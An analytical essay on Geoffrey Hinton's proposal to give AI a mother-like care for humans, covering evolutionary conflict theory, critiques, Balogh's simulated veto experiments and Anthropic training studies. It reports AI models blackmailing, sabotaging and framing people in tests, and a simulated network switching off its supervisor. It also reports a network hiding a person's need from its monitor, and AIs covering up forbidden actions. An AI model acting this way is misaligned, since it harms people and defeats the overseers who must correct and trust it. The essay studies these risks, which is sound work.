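Biologists see more conflict between mother and baby than Hinton does. In 1974 the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers explained in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* why natural selection would set a mother and her child at odds over how much she should give.

Suppose a mother is nursing one child and has other children, or may have them later. Giving this child a little more care improves its chances of surviving and having descendants by an amount B, but leaves less for her other children and reduces their chances by an amount C. She is equally related to all her children, so selection favours giving more as long as B is greater than C. The child is fully related to itself but only half related to a full brother or sister, so their loss counts half as much, and selection favours taking more until C exceeds 2B.

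The two therefore disagree whenever C lies between B and 2B. If another month of milk benefits the child by 3 and harms its siblings by 4, the mother has a net loss of 1. The child gains 3 and counts the siblings' loss as 2, so it has a net gain of 1. Selection favours a mother who weans the child and a child who resists. With half-siblings, the child's limit rises to 4B because it shares less with them. A newborn needs milk badly and takes little of it, so the conflict is small at first. The conflict grows as the child gets bigger, takes more milk and becomes able to eat other food.

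Trivers also considered how the child could win. It is too small to force its mother to nurse, so it has to influence her psychologically. A child cries to signal need, but once its mother responds to crying, it can also cry when it merely wants more than she would otherwise give. Selection then favours mothers who can tell the difference. Evolution may have given the baby ways to control its mother, as Hinton says, but in Trivers's model it also made her better at resisting them.

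A baby can get its mother out of bed because she already wants it to live, but it can't make her want something new. This does little harm to Hinton's case for building an AI that wants people to do well, but it weakens the precedent. If the baby doesn't control its mother, the pair is only one of several examples of a weak being that does well because a stronger one is fond of it. LeCun pointed out that people and many other animals are inclined to protect and befriend helpless or cute creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. A person and a kitten aren't close relatives, so in one way they resemble an AI and a human more than a mother and baby do. The comparison is also less reassuring, given how people treat the animals they eat.

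Trivers's model is a stronger objection to the claim that a mother's care is unconditional. In the model, a mother stops giving to a child when giving more would harm her other children more than it would help that child. Hinton's example of the disabled child shows that care need not depend on a child's intelligence, but it doesn't show that care continues no matter what the mother has to give up.

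The inequality describes what selection favours, and a mother need not be aware of any calculation. Godfray (1995), in *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict*, wrote that it was unclear how the genetic conflict appears in behaviour, and that many researchers were dissatisfied because the theory had made few testable predictions. He was more hopeful about newer models of how the conflict ends. The 1974 model gives good reason to expect limits to maternal care, but it is little help in finding where they lie in any particular family.

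An AI has no genes to pass on, so developers don't have to copy the limit. Hinton has given a similar reply. He told Zhao that people would build the AI mother as evolution built theirs, but so that it "cares more about us than it does about itself". If it wanted nothing except people's welfare, it would give up nothing it valued by helping them, and the conflict between the AI and humanity would disappear. But that would make it much more devoted than the mothers who are supposed to show that the idea can work. If it also valued something else, such as animals or other AIs, it could have to give up a great deal to look after people, because a superintelligence could do so much for those animals or AIs with the same resources.

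The AI would also have to be a mother to about eight billion people. Even if it were perfectly devoted, it would have to refuse a person something that would do more good elsewhere, and that person would often still want it. A fair government does the same, and people don't usually call its care unconditional.

In *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, written for the technology site Futurism, Harrison Dupré raises a different doubt about the instinct itself. Dupré accepts that pregnancy and parenthood change the brain, but points out that many women feel no immediate connection with their newborn, and that research repeatedly finds that mothers often learn to bond with their babies over time. If so, engineers may have no ready-made instinct to copy. This gives some support to Shear's emphasis on relationships, though Hinton could object that a superintelligence might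 be too powerful to correct before the bond had formed.

The social pressure that Hinton mentioned at Ai4 is even harder to copy. Harrison Dupré says it exists in nearly every part of society, not just motherhood. It affects mothers because they need other people's help and good opinion, and a superintelligence would need neither from humans. Only other AIs could put that kind of pressure on it. Hinton may partly have this in mind when he expects caring AIs to restrain a rogue one.

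### Why a mother?

Boran calls the proposal sexist, though she accepts that Hinton may not intend it that way. She says it assumes that care is feminine, that self-sacrifice is natural for women and that a mother is the default person to hold responsible. She writes that when a patriarchal society builds something dangerous, its imagined solution is "to bolt a woman onto it". Harrison Dupré cites Chelsea Conaboy, a journalist who has written a book on the subject and argues that men spent decades promoting the idea of an automatic maternal instinct and calling it science.

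Some of the wording that critics hold against Hinton isn't his. Boran cites a line in *Fortune* about giving AI "the qualities of traditional femininity", but that is Rogelberg's paraphrase of the proposal. In his own remarks, Hinton partly questions traditional ideas about gender. He told Zhao that wanting to be the boss and keep AI subservient was "a sort of classic male view of the world". He also noticed that the technology executives he was criticising probably imagine their brilliant assistant as a woman.

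Hinton saw the sexism in picturing AI as a female assistant, but he replaced the assistant with a mother. The mother has far more power, yet she still exists to look after someone else. His criticism of men who want to be in charge therefore does not answer Boran's complaint, which is about the woman's role.

Hinton could say "parent" instead of "mother" throughout, as he did at one point in the Ai4 talk, and his argument would lose little. Fathers also get up in the night, and adoptive parents look after children they did not carry and are not genetically related to. Adoptive parents may be the better example for Hinton's purpose, since an AI would not be related to people either. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, looks to caregivers in general for help with alignment, including grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers, though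 she was not replying to Hinton.

Changing the word would not answer Boran's other objection. She thinks the real divide is power, because a small, privileged group at a few companies builds AI according to its own interests and blind spots. Replacing half of the men with women would not change whom the systems serve, and the same privileged group would still decide what counts as good care for everyone else. Hinton also distrusts some of these people, and said at Ai4 in 2026 that AI regulation could not be left to Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. But he has said much more about how an AI should feel towards people than about who should decide what is good for them.

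The complaint about self-sacrifice also raises a problem for Hinton that it would not raise for Thagard, because Hinton believes AI systems are already conscious. If a system had no inner life, building it to put people first would not harm it. But by his own account, Hinton is asking developers to create a conscious being that cares less about itself than about the people it serves, and to make sure it never wants to stop.

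## Can care for people be trained into an AI, and would it last?

On 12 November 2025, three months after the Las Vegas keynote, someone at a public event in Toronto asked Hinton whether work on his proposal had begun. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) quotes his answer as "Not really." Hinton called the proposal "one of the great hopes" and said he currently saw no other way to live alongside a superintelligence with its own intentions.

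A year later, Csaba Balogh of Semmelweis University in Hungary published a paper responding directly to Hinton. Balogh built a very small simulated world and tested whether a neural network could learn to put people first and keep doing so. The evidence from large models comes from researchers at Anthropic, who were trying to stop the company's Claude models from misbehaving, not testing Hinton's idea. Their work is still relevant because a caring AI would have to behave well in situations its developers never thought of.

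### Poisoned water

Balogh argues that an AI has to be brought up before it can act as a mother, so in the paper the AI is the child. A "mother" network trains a "child" network and is then removed. Balogh asks whether the child still looks after people when it encounters new ones, continues learning and can get more reward by doing something else.

The people in this world get thirsty and ask for water, and the child has two steps to bring it. At each step it can give someone water, do its own task for a reward, do a faster version for a larger reward, or swap the water, which is sometimes poisoned, for clean water. The faster version leaves no time for helping.

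The child's care has three parts. A fixed vocabulary of harm grades what happens to a person: 1 for no harm, 0.2 for a request left unanswered until the deadline, and 0 for poisoning. Balogh sets these grades before any training, and the child cannot change them. A learned measure of acceptability then estimates how good an outcome the child can still guarantee if it takes a given action. Finally, a veto removes every action that scores below 1/2. If every action scores below 1/2, the veto leaves only those with the highest score. The child chooses among the remaining actions according to its own reward.

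The measure takes the lower of two numbers, the action's immediate grade and the best grade the child can still be sure of afterwards. Suppose someone is waiting, the water is poisoned and two steps are left:

| Action | Immediate grade | Grade counting the future | Passes the veto? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the water | 0 | 0 | No |
| Do the faster task | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| Do the ordinary task | 1 | 0.2 | No |
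| Swap the water | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Doing the ordinary task hurts nobody immediately, but it leaves the child with one step and a glass of poisoned water. The child must then either poison the person or let the deadline pass, and the better of these is worth 0.2. Swapping the water also takes a step, but the child can use the last one to hand over clean water. Balogh also ran a version that looked only at immediate harm. It could not distinguish the two actions, and in all 18 situations of this kind it chose the task and left someone thirsty.

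### Why a veto holds when a weighting fails

A simpler design would penalize the AI for causing harm. Bringing clean water earns the child 3 points. If the penalty for ignoring a request is c points, the AI will ignore the request whenever its own task is worth more than 3 + c. A penalty of 1,000 therefore stops working once the task is worth more than 1,003 points.

Shrinking the value of harmful actions has a similar weakness. If the design halves that value, a single bonus of just over 36 points is enough to make harm worthwhile. If it cuts the value to a millionth, the bonus has to be about 34 million points, which a system whose rewards keep growing could still reach.

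A veto removes the harmful action from the options, so its reward no longer matters. A finite penalty can have the same effect if the system's values are bounded. If they all lie between −M and M, a penalty above 2M puts even the highest-valued forbidden action below the lowest-valued permitted one. The veto is safer because it doesn't require knowing M.

This helps clarify Hinton's demand that an AI care about people more than about itself. If "more" means giving people's welfare a greater weight, a large enough gain to the AI will still outweigh it. A mother's care works this way in Trivers's model, where a large enough loss to her other children outweighs it. Balogh's stricter approach gives people's welfare priority, but in a matched comparison, the child with the veto earned about a third as much as one that could do as it liked.

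### What the child did after the mother left

During the upbringing, the mother network checks every action the child proposes. If an action is harmful, the child's attempt ends without a reward and the mother acts in its place, so nobody gets hurt. Meanwhile, the child's measure learns to reproduce the mother's judgements.

In one test, the mother left after 16 updates in a world of two people. The child then entered a world of four, and Balogh raised the reward for the child's own task from 2 to 60. In all five runs, harm stayed at the unavoidable minimum. The child could deal with strangers because its measure used a description of the situation without names. An early version that had learned the names Anna and Béla failed a newcomer called Cili in a quarter to a third of cases.

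Balogh then made the test harder by letting the child's internal representation change. In a second small world, the child had to answer people without using a harmful word, and further training deliberately made the harmful and harmless words look alike inside the network. A checking rule accepted each proposed change only if the network could still make every required judgement by a safe margin. Otherwise, it tried a smaller one or made no change. In one run it rejected 72 of 120 changes outright.

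None of the 486 episodes with the protected networks involved avoidable harm, and the networks completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word. In 54 of the water episodes, it was already too late to help safely, and the child let the deadline pass instead of poisoning someone. Balogh also trained three networks the same way but without the checking rule. One allowed harmful words in 18 cases, and the other two blocked every action in some situations, leaving no way to help a thirsty person.

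Balogh takes the results as support for Hinton's view that developers can separate care from capability, but the support is modest. Although the protected networks got much better at an unrelated task, the rule preserved their care partly by preventing them from learning some things.

The episodes cover every starting situation with a pending request in worlds of two to four people, so the result does not depend on which situations were sampled. But each episode lasts at most two actions, and Balogh supplied a correct model of what every action leads to. The description of the world was also complete, with 27 roles that an action could play. When Balogh allowed two people to ask for water at once, the old judgements permitted unsafe actions because the description covered only one of them. A chatbot would have to work out from ordinary language who needs what, which Balogh leaves to later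 work.

One test with criteria fixed in advance failed overall, partly because Balogh had set the limit on harm below the unavoidable amount. But one of the five children also caused a good deal of avoidable harm, because its measure had learned only the immediate consequences of its actions.

The most important limit for Hinton's argument is that Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism. The proofs assume that nothing can tamper with the veto or the checking rule, whereas Hinton expects a superintelligence to be able to change any part of itself and hopes that it won't want to. Balogh's tests show that the veto holds when the child's temptations grow, but they didn't make the child cleverer than its mother, which is the case that worries Hinton.

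Balogh did give the child some power over its supervisors in two other trials. In one, it could switch the mother off. When the reward for helping people was less than about 82% of the reward for its own task, the child could get more reward by switching her off. This broke no rule of care, because the rules protected thirsty people but not the mother.

In the other trial, the child could hide a person's need from the observer that reported on it. A child whose measure learned from reports hid the need on almost every step. The reports showed no harm, but the real harm was 22 times the unavoidable level. A child whose measure followed the person's actual condition did not hide the need when doing so would hurt someone. The trial illustrates the worry that an AI might learn to look caring without being caring. This matters for today's chatbots because companies train them partly on people's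 ratings, which are more like reports than like a person's actual condition.

### Teaching Claude the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used the blackmail test that Hinton cites to measure whether training can improve a large model's behaviour. It also used two similar tests, in which a model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. The researchers concluded that this happened because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, so when the model had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned from writing about AI, including science fiction.

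The researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then had the model write new answers under extra instructions that led it to reason about its values, and trained it on those answers without the instructions. This reduced the rate to about 3%. The model behaved well in both sets of answers, so the improvement seems to have come from the reasoning in the second set.

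The next experiment is more relevant to Hinton's proposal. The researchers trained the model on chats in which a user, not the model, faced an ethical dilemma, and the model only gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read) of these chats worked as well as training on a set of test-like scenarios 28 times as large. The model trained on advice also did best overall in a broader automated audit. Training directly on test-like scenarios had improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test scores would have thought the model much safer than it was.

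Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AIs that behaved admirably. Together, these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic describes a related method, Model Spec Midtraining, which teaches a model the content of such a document so that later alignment training generalizes better.

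These results fit Hinton's advice in Vienna to start with the data. They don't test the order he recommended, because the models had already been trained on a lot of ordinary text, including bad behaviour, before they were trained on the good examples.

It is also unclear how much of what the models learned was care. The most effective extra instructions told the model to be honest, follow established rules and leave the final decision to humans. In one published example, a model trained on the advice chats declines to blackmail the engineer and accepts its own shutdown, largely because the company's leaders had approved the shutdown. The model behaves well, but as much out of respect for legitimate authority as out of concern for the engineer. These tests cannot separate the two motives, and Hinton's proposal requires an AI that would treat people well even when it no longer deferred to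 them.

The good behaviour also depended partly on the character the model was playing. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude believed than when they asked "what do you think". Hinton has complained that a model trained on everything can take on many personalities. If care belongs to only one of them, it could disappear when the model takes on another.

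Seven months later Jack Lindsey, a colleague at Anthropic whose team studies what happens inside models, gave a less encouraging account. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues had set out to find methods that worked and reported some that did not. But Lindsey was writing after Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. I would trust his account more as a guide to how well training works in general, and take the advice experiment as evidence that better results are possible.

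Checking whether an AI cares about people is also getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who want to know why a model was kind will increasingly have to examine its internal activity, because they can't rely on its written explanation.

### Would a caring AI stay that way?

Hinton has argued that an AI that cared about people would not remove that care, just as a mother would refuse to turn off her instincts. But EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that he has doubts about this too. On 20 October 2026, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, he questioned whether developers could give an AI a protective disposition that would last if the system could modify its own code. The article relays a report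 by the news agency EFE, which ABC Color published as *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). Hinton had not given up on the goal, and he told *The Telegraph* at the festival that if people don't make AI systems that really care about them, "we're toast."

Hinton expects care to last because an AI would try to preserve its values. This argument is strongest when the AI deliberately decides whether to change them, but it applies equally to bad values. An AI that had learned to keep people alive and healthy, but placed no value on their freedom, would refuse a correction that made it let people climb mountains. It would foresee more deaths and judge them by its current values, just as a better AI would use its own values to reject becoming cruel.

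Hinton could answer that an AI that cared about people would want to find out what is good for them. That would help it correct factual mistakes, just as a good doctor drops a treatment on learning that it doesn't work, but it wouldn't help if the AI understood that people wanted to climb and gave that wish no weight.

Balogh found a small version of this problem. In one trial, the mother taught a rule that was too cautious in one place and had a gap in another. A child that could not revise its measure kept both faults, while one that kept learning from what happened to people corrected both. A third child, which also learned from its own reward, corrected the excessive caution but exploited the gap in four runs out of five. An AI therefore needs to accept some influences on its values and resist others, and a general unwillingness to change does not distinguish between them. Balogh also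 built a version that checked every update against a fixed table of judgements, but notes that it would preserve a wrong table as reliably as a right one.

Value preservation offers less protection against gradual drift, because an AI can drift without deciding to change its values. A father who would never agree to stop loving his children can still grow distant from them over ten years of overwork. An AI's values could similarly shift as its developers retrain it or it learns from its work.

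Balogh's figures show how someone who tested only the child's behaviour could miss such a shift. Balogh added to the child's training a source that rated everything as perfectly acceptable. When this source had a quarter of the influence, the grade for leaving a request unanswered rose from 0.2 to 0.4, still below the veto's threshold of 0.5, so the child's decisions stayed the same. At 40% the grade was rising towards 0.52, and after 27 updates the veto began to let harmful actions through. Even then the child did not start harming people at once, because it first had to discover that it could now profit from those actions. In runs where the source had 40% to 55% of the influence, it took another 129 to 535 steps before more than one choice in a thousand was wrong.

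The harmful influence may not be visible in the training data. Balogh cites experiments in which one language model picked up another's traits from its output, even when that output was only a series of numbers. This happened when the two models had the same origin or were closely matched. A superintelligence that trained its successor could pass on a flaw in this way without either detecting it.

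A superintelligence that cared about people would have a reason to watch for drift, and it would probably detect it far better than people can. But if it compared each new version with the previous one, many small changes could pass and add up to a large one. Comparing every version with the original could stop the drift, but it would also preserve whatever the developers had got wrong.
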